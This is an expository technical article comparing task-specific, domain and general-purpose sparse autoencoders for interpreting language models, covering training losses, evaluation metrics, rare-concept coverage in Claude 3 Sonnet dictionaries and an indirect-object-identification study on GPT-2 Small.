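# Task-specific and general-purpose sparse autoencoders for explaining a model's behaviour

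## What a sparse autoencoder is and how two are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reconstruct the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to interpret those entries as concepts, such as legal terminology or DNA sequences. The literature has grown quickly, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 studies on language processing. Most SAEs are trained on broad web text, and researchers use the same dictionary for every question about a model. An SAE can also be trained on text from one field, or on the prompts of a single task, and it may then explain the model's behaviour there more cleanly and completely.

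### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which an SAE takes as input. The activation often comes from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied small research models including Pythia-70M, whose residual stream activations each have 512 numbers.

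These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time, because a single unit of a network tends to respond in several unrelated contexts. Much of the field therefore works from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations rather than to any one coordinate. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) sets out a strong version, in which each activation is approximately a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary that all activations share.

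The dictionary has to be large because a model seems to represent far more than 512 concepts. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles, but many more if they may overlap a little. Overlap causes interference, since a strong signal along one direction also registers weakly along its neighbours, but this does little harm when each concept is rare and few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues, whose account Cunningham and colleagues follow, call this superposition. It remains a hypothesis about how models store concepts. If it holds, a search for directions that combine sparsely might recover those concepts.

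### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $f$, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the directions of the dictionary, and their number is its width. Each direction, together with its activation on every token, is a latent. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make a loss small, and in the basic design this loss is the squared error plus a penalty for using the dictionary:

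$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

Here $\lVert f \rVert_1$ is the sum of the latents' activations, which are never negative, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted relative to accuracy. Training uses no labels, so nobody specifies which concepts the SAE should find.

A toy example with two dimensions and three directions shows how the loss trades accuracy for sparsity. Let the directions be $d_1$ = (1, 0), $d_2$ = (0, 1) and $d_3$ = (0.6, 0.8), each of length one, and let the encoder measure how far an activation extends along each of them, with no biases. The activation $x$ = (3, 4.5) gives 3, 4.5 and 5.4. If the SAE can keep only one latent, it keeps the third, and the reconstruction is 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32). The error $x - \hat{x}$ is (−0.24, 0.18), with a squared length of 0.09. Keeping the first two latents instead would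 rebuild $x$ exactly, as 3 times $d_1$ plus 4.5 times $d_2$. But with $\lambda$ = 0.1, the loss is 0.09 + 0.54 = 0.63 for the single latent and 0 + 0.75 = 0.75 for the pair, so the sparser description has the lower loss despite its error. These losses are the same whether the model itself uses $d_3$ or uses $d_1$ and $d_2$.

The main variants differ in how they decide which latents stay on.

- A ReLU encoder sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest to the penalty. This penalty charges for size as well as number, so it also shrinks the latents that survive: in the toy case the third would settle at 5.35 instead of 5.4.
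- A TopK encoder, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, keeps the $k$ largest values and needs no penalty. BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, shares the budget across a batch, so that some tokens get more latents than others.
- A JumpReLU encoder gives each latent a learned threshold, zeroes anything below it and passes anything above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it with a penalty on the number of active latents.

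In the toy case, a ReLU encoder would need a bias of −4.5 to set $d_2$'s activation to zero on this token. That bias would also weaken $d_2$ on every other token, including those where it belongs. A threshold just above 4.5 sets the activation to zero here and leaves activations above the threshold unchanged.

### Sparsity and reconstruction

Three numbers appear in nearly every comparison. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token:

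$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction accounts for:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}$$

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean. Loss recovered looks at the model's output instead. One replaces the activation with its reconstruction in the middle of the model's computation, measures the loss on predicting the next token, and compares:

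$$LR = \frac{H_0 - H_{SAE}}{H_0 - H_{orig}}$$

$H_{orig}$ is the loss of the intact model, $H_{SAE}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace it.

Loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is, because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much. If the loss were 3.0 for the intact model, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros, the score would be about 98%, although a rise of 0.2 makes a language model seriously worse. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, recovers 98.2% of the loss by this measure, yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

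Neither score means much without the L0. In the toy case, a second latent reduced the error from 0.09 to zero without any direction in the dictionary improving. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe sparsity and accuracy as competing objectives, since for a given training method and width, making an SAE sparser usually makes it less accurate. An SAE with 200 active latents per token will usually explain more variance than one with 20, so this comparison doesn't show which has the better dictionary. For this reason Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations, recommend training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200 and comparing the full curves of score against L0. The other scores also change with L0. In the SAEBench tests, a lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret, while a higher one improved reconstruction.

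The two autoencoders must also have the same width. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reproduce every activation with one active latent and still have no structure worth studying. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the comparison must use the same data and the same method of inserting the reconstruction. Explained variance is relative to the variance of one dataset, so values from different datasets are not directly comparable.

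Even in a fair comparison, better reconstruction is weaker evidence of a better SAE than it looks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations of 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare, and trained four types of SAE on them with the correct width and L0. All four reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three found only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best, TopK, found 43%. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common. Real activations have correlations that these artificial ones lack, though it is hard to see why that would make the true directions easier to find.

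### Scoring how readable a latent is

A dictionary may have tens of thousands of latents or more, too many for people to inspect, so researchers mostly use language models to interpret them. One model is given passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A model then receives the description and new passages, and predicts where the latent will be active. Cunningham and colleagues used the correlation between predicted and actual activations as the score. A latent described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it got 0.55, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" got −0.11. SAEBench uses a simpler version in which the model only picks out which passages activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy.

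These scores can be high even when a description is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a case where the description "stop" scored well for a unit that responds to the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". Random passages rarely contain "stop", so testing on them rarely reveals the mistake. The problem gets worse as latents become more specific, so it is a concern for any dictionary trained on narrow text.

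Scores also vary between runs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and concluded that a difference below about 0.016 between two single runs is not reliable. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), and these scored 0.88 for readability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. A cosine of 0.8 still leaves an SAE a good deal of room to learn, so "random" overstates the handicap. Even so, quite different dictionaries can reach a high average score, and a small advantage on it is not convincing evidence that one SAE is better.

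Two common defects do not show up in such an average. One is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several narrower latents. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, found separate latents for the apostrophe in contractions like "I'll" and in those like "don't". Feature splitting tends to increase with wider dictionaries.

Feature absorption occurs when a narrow latent activates in place of a broad one on some tokens, so the broad latent is inactive even though its concept is present. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate it with a latent for words starting with S that activates on 95% of them but not on an arbitrary 5%, where another latent has absorbed the information.

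Splitting and absorption can both mislead someone who explains a behaviour by listing the active latents. Splitting makes the list long, and each latent on it covers only a fragment of a concept. With absorption, a latent may be inactive even though the model represents its concept.

### Reconstruction, readability and control

Makelov and colleagues judge a dictionary on a given task by its reconstruction, readability and control. Separating these three is useful well beyond the task they chose. For reconstruction, they check whether the model still performs the task when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$, and whether it fails when only the error remains. For readability, they check whether latents line up with properties of the prompt that matter for the task, so that a latent is active on most prompts with the property and on few without it. For control, they change a handful of latents and check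 whether the model's answer changes in the intended way.

An edit for the purpose of control has to keep the reconstruction error out of the result. If an experimenter changes the latents from $f$ to $f'$ and simply inserts the new reconstruction, the model loses whatever the SAE had failed to rebuild, and the edit gets the blame or the credit. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the error back, which comes to

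$$x' = x + W_{dec}(f' - f)$$

In the toy case, switching off the third latent this way leaves (−0.24, 0.18), the part of the activation that the dictionary never captured.

An SAE can pass one of these tests and fail another. It may rebuild an activation closely with latents that nobody can name, and a latent with a clear description may have no effect on the answer. Changing the answer by editing latents also doesn't establish how the model normally produces it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit worked through a route that the model had not been using. Standard benchmarks are of limited help here. Chanin examined two SAEBench scores that switch latents off and measure the effect on classifiers, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation. At some settings, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. Although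 their results are harder to generalise, tests on the behaviour being explained are more directly relevant.

### The choice of training text

An SAE learns from the activations that a model produces on a chosen body of text. A general dictionary comes from broad web or pretraining text. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, is the ready-made option that researchers use most often. A domain dictionary comes from text in one field or kind of use. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained theirs on about 195,000 medical questions with answers. A task dictionary comes only from prompts for one defined task. Makelov and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs on sentences that GPT-2 Small must complete with the right name.

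One can also adapt a general dictionary. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes an SAE trained first on the pretraining text of GPT-4o's base model and then on chat conversations. Other adapted dictionaries keep the original latents unchanged and add new ones.

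## Rare concepts in the dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet

An SAE can only explain a behaviour in terms of the latents it has, and a general dictionary may have none for a concept that matters in one specialised field. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of three widths on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model of early 2024. They found that the rarer a concept was in the training text, the wider a dictionary had to be before it was likely to include a latent for that concept.

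*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post about the work, points out that coverage is separate from specificity. A latent is specific if its concept is nearly always present when the latent is active. Coverage is the probability that an important concept has a latent at all, so a dictionary of perfectly specific latents can still have poor coverage.

### Coverage at three widths

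All three SAEs took their input from the residual stream at the middle layer and used a ReLU encoder. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
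| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

Multiplying the width by 32 therefore gave only about 11 times as many live latents. A latent for a concept that occurs less than once in 10 million tokens would often look dead in this sample, so some of the latents counted as dead may just represent rare concepts.

To test whether a dictionary covered a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a description of each, and a person judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept or some part of it. "Mid-20th century physicists" did not count, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" made it just specific enough.

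When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in the widest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They concluded that the model contains many more concepts than they had found.

That conclusion is plausible, though the 60% is a rough figure because the test misses a borough's latent if it comes sixth in the ranking. The model could also know a borough without having a separate direction for it in the middle layer, by representing it as a combination of broader concepts. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A reconstruction can thus carry information about a concept that has no latent of its own, but someone reading the list of active latents may fail to recognise the concept.

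### Frequency and width

The researchers then looked at which concepts were missing. They took between 100 and 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that occurred often almost always had a latent, while rare ones did not. The researchers counted names by searching for each one between two spaces, which overstates the frequency of some, such as lead.

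In each dictionary, a concept was more likely than not to have a latent if its frequency was above a certain cut-off. This cut-off was similar in all four categories, and always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The widest dictionary had 12 million live latents, so a concept had an even chance of having a latent if it occurred slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. Rescaling frequency by the number of live latents made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide.

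By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If 65% of latents were dead, as in the widest dictionary, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion latents in total.

The rule comes from three dictionaries for one layer of one model, and from concepts that a single unambiguous word can name. The number of matches can also rise with width by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents in image models to labelled concepts, and the matching score rose steadily with width even for an untrained SAE. Chance is a less likely explanation for the Claude results, because a match required a description that named the concept, but an untrained dictionary would be a useful control.

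Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's chance of getting a latent depends on its frequency in the SAEs' training text or in Claude's pretraining text, because the two texts were very similar. Training an SAE on domain text changes only the first frequency. If a concept has no latent because the model itself rarely saw it and represents it weakly, domain training will help less than the rule suggests.

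### How training allocates latents

A simple model of SAE training explains why rare concepts get left out. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models training as dividing a fixed number of latents among concepts. In the simplest case, concept $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, always with strength 1, and the concepts' directions are all at right angles to each other.

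If a concept has no latent, the SAE fails to rebuild it and incurs a squared error of 1 on each token where it occurs. If it has one, the error falls to zero and the sparsity penalty adds $\lambda$. A latent for concept $i$ therefore reduces the average loss per token by

$$G_i = p_i\,(1 - \lambda)$$

For a concept of strength $a_i$, the error removed is $a_i^2$ and the penalty is $\lambda a_i$, so the reduction becomes

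$$G_i = p_i\,(a_i^2 - \lambda a_i)$$

if one ignores the slight shrinkage that a ReLU encoder causes. The value of a latent is thus the frequency of its concept times the error it removes, net of the penalty. When all concepts are equally strong, only frequency differs between them, and the lowest loss comes from giving the $m$ available latents to the $m$ most frequent concepts.

The cut-off then depends on how quickly frequencies fall. Templeton and colleagues suggest a connection to Zipf's law, by which the $r$-th most common item in a population is about $1/r$ as frequent as the most common one. If $p_r = C/r$, the last concept to get a latent has the frequency

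$$p_m = \frac{C}{m}$$

Doubling the number of latents halves the cut-off. $C$ is the fraction of tokens on which the most common concept occurs, so it can't exceed 1, and the cut-off is at most $1/m$. The measured cut-offs agree with this, as they were slightly below $1/m$, although the derivation doesn't require $C$ to be so close to 1.

The same formula implies that a rare concept has little effect on the loss. In a dictionary of a million latents, the last one reduces the loss by only a millionth as much as the first, so leaving it out would barely change the explained variance.

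### A concept made 1,000 times more frequent

Suppose medical text makes up 0.1% of web text and a certain drug is named only there. If the name occurs once in 100 million tokens of web text, it occurs once in 100,000 tokens of medical text. With $C$ = 1 for both, a general dictionary needs 100 million live latents to include the drug, while a dictionary trained only on medical text needs 100,000.

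One can check this by comparing two dictionaries of 100,000 latents, one trained on web text and the other on medical text, with $\lambda$ = 0.1. On web text, the least valuable latent represents a concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, and it reduces the average loss by 0.9/100,000, or 9 × 10⁻⁶. Using that latent for the drug instead would reduce the loss by only 9 × 10⁻⁹, so the total loss would rise. On medical text, a latent for the drug reduces the loss by 9 × 10⁻⁶, just enough to include it in the dictionary. Adding extra medical text to web text has an intermediate effect. If the added text made up 10% of the mixture, the dictionary would need about a million latents to include one for the drug.

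The general dictionary also needs more training text. Templeton and colleagues assume for their own estimate that an SAE must encounter a concept some fixed number of times to learn it. If this holds and the number is 1,000, the general dictionary needs 100 billion tokens and the medical one 100 million. The compute for training an SAE scales with its width times the number of tokens, so the general dictionary would take a million times as much compute to train as the medical one.

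These numbers are an illustration, and they depend on several assumptions:

- Each concept gets exactly one latent. In the Claude dictionaries, San Francisco had one latent at the smallest width, two at the middle width and eleven at the largest.
- Every latent removes the same error. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, a concept of half the strength saves 0.2 on each occurrence instead of 0.9, so it would have to occur 4.5 times as often to get a latent.
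- Concepts occur independently and their directions don't overlap. When concepts tend to occur together, an SAE may merge them into one latent.
- Training finds the best allocation.
- Frequencies follow the same curve, $C/r$, in both kinds of text.

The result depends heavily on how steeply concept frequency falls with rank. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they activate, and found that frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other. If concepts followed these curves, making one 1,000 times more frequent would reduce the necessary width by a factor of about 11,000 or 180,000, respectively. Michaud and colleagues convert the slopes into exponents of roughly −1.5 to −1.7, which would lower the factor to between 60 and 100, but this conversion doesn't seem to follow from their formula. The frequencies of latents may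 also differ from those of concepts because of splitting and absorption, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

### Tests on artificial activations

An experimenter who creates artificial activations chooses the concepts and their frequencies, and so can test the rule directly. According to the rule, the SAEs in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues should have found every true direction, since they had enough latents. They found the common directions first, as predicted, but they found far fewer directions in total than predicted.

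A second version of the experiment gave all 3,200 directions the same frequency. TopK now found 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK found only three directions, and JumpReLU and a fourth design, Matryoshka, did about as badly. Rarity can't explain those failures, so it is doubtful that raising a concept's frequency is always enough for an autoencoder to find it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on the more realistic data of *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 concepts of unequal frequency. Some concepts are correlated, and some are nested inside others, as "golden retriever" is inside "dog". Chanin later assumed that such SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent concepts, as the rule implies. Even the best design learned them imperfectly, with an average F1 score of about 0.88. F1 is high only if a latent activates on most occurrences of its concept and rarely activates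 without it. Linear probes, which are classifiers trained with labels on the same activations, reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute such imperfections partly to the shortage of latents. When a dictionary has fewer latents than there are concepts, it can lower its error by mixing the concepts that have no latent into the latents it has. If this happens in real models, a general dictionary that is too narrow misses rare concepts and also has less clean latents for common ones.

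Rare concepts also go missing because they are learned slowly. A latent's decoder direction changes only on tokens where the latent is active, so under ordinary gradient descent, a latent that is active 1,000 times less often than another receives updates about 1,000 times smaller on average. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove that rescaling the updates in a certain way gives rare and common concepts the same local learning rate. Their method, BeFOND, combines this rescaling with a slower, iterative replacement for the encoder. On artificial data, it detected rare concepts with few misses or false alarms.

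BeFOND also did well on the small model Gemma 2 2B, where, with 524,000 latents, it matched the Gemma Scope dictionaries at detecting concepts with single latents. It needed about 6 million training tokens, while the Gemma Scope dictionaries used 8 billion. The test didn't focus on rare concepts, so it is only indirect evidence about how well BeFOND covers them. Still, some of the gaps in general dictionaries may come from their training rather than their width. If so, better training could reduce the advantage of using domain text.

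### A wider general dictionary

A wide enough general dictionary would include the same concepts as a domain dictionary, but training it would take a great deal of compute. Templeton and colleagues thought it likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that finding them in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. Anthropic has not published the model's size, but one guess in the discussion of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* is that its residual stream has about 8,200 numbers. If so, an SAE with a billion latents would have about 16 trillion weights.

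Some of the extra width also goes to dividing concepts more finely. The larger Claude dictionaries gained latents for new concepts, such as a group about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary, but they also divided San Francisco among eleven latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* argues that larger SAEs may learn narrow combinations of concepts because these improve sparsity. In its 2025 experiments, width had no simple relation to how well single latents detected known concepts.

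The loss can favour a latent for a combination of common concepts over one for a rare new concept. Suppose two common concepts of strength 1, at right angles, occur together on one token in 1,000, and let $\lambda$ again be 0.1. With a latent for each concept, the penalty on such a token is 0.2. A single extra latent for the combination would have an activation of √2 and a penalty of 0.141, which reduces the loss by 0.059 each time the combination occurs. A latent for a new concept reduces the loss by 0.9 each time that concept occurs. The latent for the combination therefore reduces the total loss more, unless the new concept occurs more than about once in 15,000 tokens. Most specialised concepts are far rarer than that in web text.

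Some concepts could take up even more of a dictionary's latents. The days of the week, for example, may lie around a circle in the space of activations, and an SAE can keep reducing its loss by covering such a shape with more and narrower latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which the most frequent concept behaved this way, and the dictionary captured only 3 million concepts. This extreme case may be unusual. When they trained SAEs on artificial shapes where the concept's strength also varied, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, and the Gemma Scope dictionaries they examined had few nearly identical directions. Michaud and colleagues leave open how many latents real SAEs lose in this way.

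Vafaii and colleagues compared dictionaries with widths from 16,000 to 524,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Over this range, the scores of standard SAEs largely levelled off, while those of BeFOND kept rising. A domain dictionary also has to divide its width between new concepts and fragments of common ones, but more of those concepts belong to its domain.

There may also be a limit to how wide a general dictionary has to be. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, points out that a model's parameter count limits how many concepts it can represent, so it is unclear whether finding all of them would take more compute than training the model. A related estimate, from the discussion of the same critical post, is that the number of things a model can learn grows with the square of the size of its residual stream. For a residual stream of 8,200 numbers, the square is about 67 million. The true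 limit could be some multiple or fraction of this, and something a model has learned is not necessarily a concept with its own direction.

If the figure were right, a dictionary of 67 million live latents would have room for every concept, including one that occurs once in a billion tokens. But an SAE that needs 1,000 examples of that concept would still have to train on a trillion tokens of web text, whereas domain text would provide them in fewer tokens.

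### Omissions with other causes

A concept's strength and geometry, as well as its frequency, affect whether it gets a latent. A stronger concept in the same activations can hide a weaker one, even when both are common. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that geometry matters for several types of encoder. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits only concepts that such a boundary can separate from the rest. A TopK encoder activates the same number of latents for every input, which works badly when some concepts need many dimensions and others need one.

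Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial clusters of points and found that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had low F1 scores on a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others. They found similar problems in a small language model trained on formal languages and in an image model. The Claude dictionaries all use ReLU encoders, so some of their gaps may arise because a concept is not linearly separable from others. More examples of such a concept would not give it a clean latent, though a different encoder might.

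## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). Makelov and colleagues used it to compare task dictionaries, trained only on such sentences, with general dictionaries, trained on web pages from OpenWebText. They also built a third kind of dictionary from labels to benchmark the other two.

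First names are common on the web, so if a general dictionary lacks features for them, rarity is probably not the reason. Sentences of this pattern are much less common, and completing them requires other information, such as which of the two names has occurred twice.

### The task and its circuit

Three attributes describe each prompt. IO is the name of the indirect object (Mary), and S is the name of the subject (John), which occurs twice. Pos is the order of the two names, so "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to" differs from the first sentence only in Pos.

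Wang and colleagues had already traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and the better they match, the more it copies from that token. In simplified form, the IOI circuit works as follows:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before, and record which name it is and where it first stood.
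2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last token, "to".
3. There it changes the queries of the name mover heads so that they match "John" less well. These heads therefore copy "Mary", which becomes the model's prediction.

Other heads partly take over when a name mover fails, so intervening on one head may have little effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore intervened on whole groups of heads with the same role. They measured the effect mainly by the logit difference, the log-probability of the IO name minus that of the S name. On their prompts, which used 216 names and three sentence templates, GPT-2 Small gave the right answer about 91% of the time. The logit difference averaged 3.3, which corresponds to the IO name being about 27 times as likely as the S name.

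### A dictionary built from labels

The supervised benchmark approximates each activation $x$ as the average over all prompts plus one direction for each attribute:

$$\hat{x} = \mathbb{E}[x] + u_{IO} + u_{S} + u_{Pos}$$

To find the direction for Mary as indirect object, one averages the activations of all prompts with that label and subtracts the overall average:

$$u_{IO=Mary} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid IO = Mary] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

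This works because the prompts with Mary as indirect object include the various subjects and both orders in roughly the usual proportions, so the other attributes average out. If Mary nearly always came first, the direction for Mary would also contain part of the direction for the order. For tasks where attributes vary together, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the directions jointly by least squares.

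An edit is then simple arithmetic. To change the indirect object from Mary to Mike, one subtracts Mary's direction and adds Mike's:

$$x' = x - u_{IO=Mary} + u_{IO=Mike}$$

The quality of the approximation depends heavily on the choice of labels. When Makelov and colleagues labelled the first, second and third names in the sentence instead of the names' roles, the approximation was poor. Labelling each name together with its position gave almost the same reconstructions as the original three attributes. The benchmark is good largely because Wang and colleagues had already worked out which attributes the model uses.

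The supervised directions also revealed a new detail of the known circuit. In one name mover head in layer 10, the query reduces attention to both names, so the head depends on their order to tell them apart. Unusually, this query represents all three attributes at once, which made it useful for studying faults in the SAEs.

### Training the three dictionaries

Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the queries, keys, values and outputs of the circuit's heads. Each of these vectors has 64 numbers. Both kinds of SAE in the main comparison had ReLU encoders.

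| | Supervised | Task | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20,000 labelled prompts | 20,000 prompts without labels | 250 million activations from web text |
| Width | about 500 | 1,024 | 8,192, of which 20–90% were dead |
| Active per activation | 3 | mostly under 25, on task prompts | mostly 2–12, on web text |

The task and general dictionaries thus differ in much more than their training text, which makes it harder to say why one did better.

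### Sufficiency and necessity

The sufficiency test measures how much of the logit difference remains when reconstructions replace the activations of a group of heads.

The necessity test removes the reconstruction and keeps the error. Removing it entirely would also take away information that all the prompts share, such as their grammar, so the experimenters put the average activation in its place:

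$$x' = \mathbb{E}[x] + (x - \hat{x})$$

If the error contains nothing relevant to the task, performance should fall as far as it does with the average alone. The score compares the two:

$$N = 1 - \frac{|D_{mean} - D_{error}|}{|D_{mean} - D_{orig}|}$$

$D_{orig}$ is the logit difference of the intact model, $D_{mean}$ is its value with the average alone, and $D_{error}$ is its value with the average plus the error. If these were 3.3, 0.3 and 0.9, the score would be 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8, because the error restores a fifth of the logit difference that the average removed.

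The supervised dictionaries did well on both tests. The task dictionaries did clearly worse but kept much of the relevant information, and the general ones did notably worse still. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, the researchers suggest that the task prompts fit the task better than web text did. That is plausible, since only some of the latents in a general dictionary were active on the task prompts.

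### Changing an attribute with a few latents

Makelov and colleagues also tested whether a dictionary separates the attributes from one another, which passing the first test does not show. They tried to change one attribute without changing the others.

Suppose the aim is again to change Mary to Mike. One runs the model on the original prompt and on a counterfactual prompt that is identical except for this name, which gives the activations $x_s$ and $x_t$. The SAE breaks each into its active latents. The experimenter may then remove some latents of the first and add some of the second, at most $k$ in total, to bring $x_s$ as close as possible to $x_t$:

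$$\min_{R,\,A}\ \Big\lVert x_s - \sum_{i \in R} f_i d_i + \sum_{i \in A} g_i d_i - x_t \Big\rVert_2 \quad \text{with } |R \cup A| \le k$$

$R$ and $A$ are the sets of latents to remove and add, $f_i$ and $g_i$ are their activations on the two prompts, and $d_i$ are their directions. Trying every combination would take too long, so a greedy algorithm searches for a good one. It runs separately on each prompt and doesn't require a description of any latent. A dictionary can therefore do well even if it represents Mary with different latents in different sentences.

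The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next token as it does when the experimenter inserts the true activation $x_t$. But an edit could succeed by replacing nearly everything. An SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order could exchange a single latent for another and change any attribute, although it would not have separated the attributes at all. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. The weight of a latent is

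$$w_i = \frac{(f_i d_i) \cdot (\hat{x} - b_{dec})}{\lVert \hat{x} - b_{dec} \rVert_2^2}$$

and the weights of all active latents add up to 1. If three latents contributed vectors of length 3, 2 and 1 at right angles, their weights would be 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14. Removing 64% of the reconstruction would then be reasonable when changing the first attribute, but excessive when changing the third.

Supervised edits, which exchange one direction for another, matched the true intervention more than 80% of the time. Changing 2, 4 or 6 latents in the task dictionaries could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. The most successful of these edits removed more of the reconstruction than the supervised edits did, though not all of it. Edits to the subject's name were mostly uninformative, because the model's prediction often matched the true intervention without any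 edit.

General dictionaries often required changing 32 or more latents to produce a noticeable effect, and sometimes changing 32 was not enough. These edits often removed a total weight close to 1, which is almost the whole reconstruction, so they give little evidence that the dictionary has isolated an attribute.

A further comparison shows how weak this result is. Makelov and colleagues trained task dictionaries with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. These did much worse than ordinary task dictionaries and about as well as the general ones. Training the directions on task prompts therefore helped control the model, but training them on web text gave no visible advantage over random directions.

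Random directions are a stronger baseline than they may seem. With 1,024 of them in 64 dimensions, the closest to any given target would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with it, and a sum of several can come closer. The frozen dictionaries also had encoders fitted to the task prompts, while the general dictionaries did not. The result implies only that a general dictionary's directions were of little use for these edits, not that they are meaningless.

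### Readable latents in both kinds

For readability, the researchers gave each latent an F1 score against properties of the prompt, such as Mary being the indirect object. The score combines precision, the share of the latent's active prompts that have the property, with recall, the share of prompts with the property on which the latent is active:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

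If Mary is the indirect object in 50 prompts, and a latent is active on 30 of those and 10 others, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.67. A latent that is always active would get the same F1 score for "the indirect object comes first", because that is true of half the prompts. The researchers mostly required an F1 score of at least 0.8, which guarantees that precision and recall are both at least two thirds.

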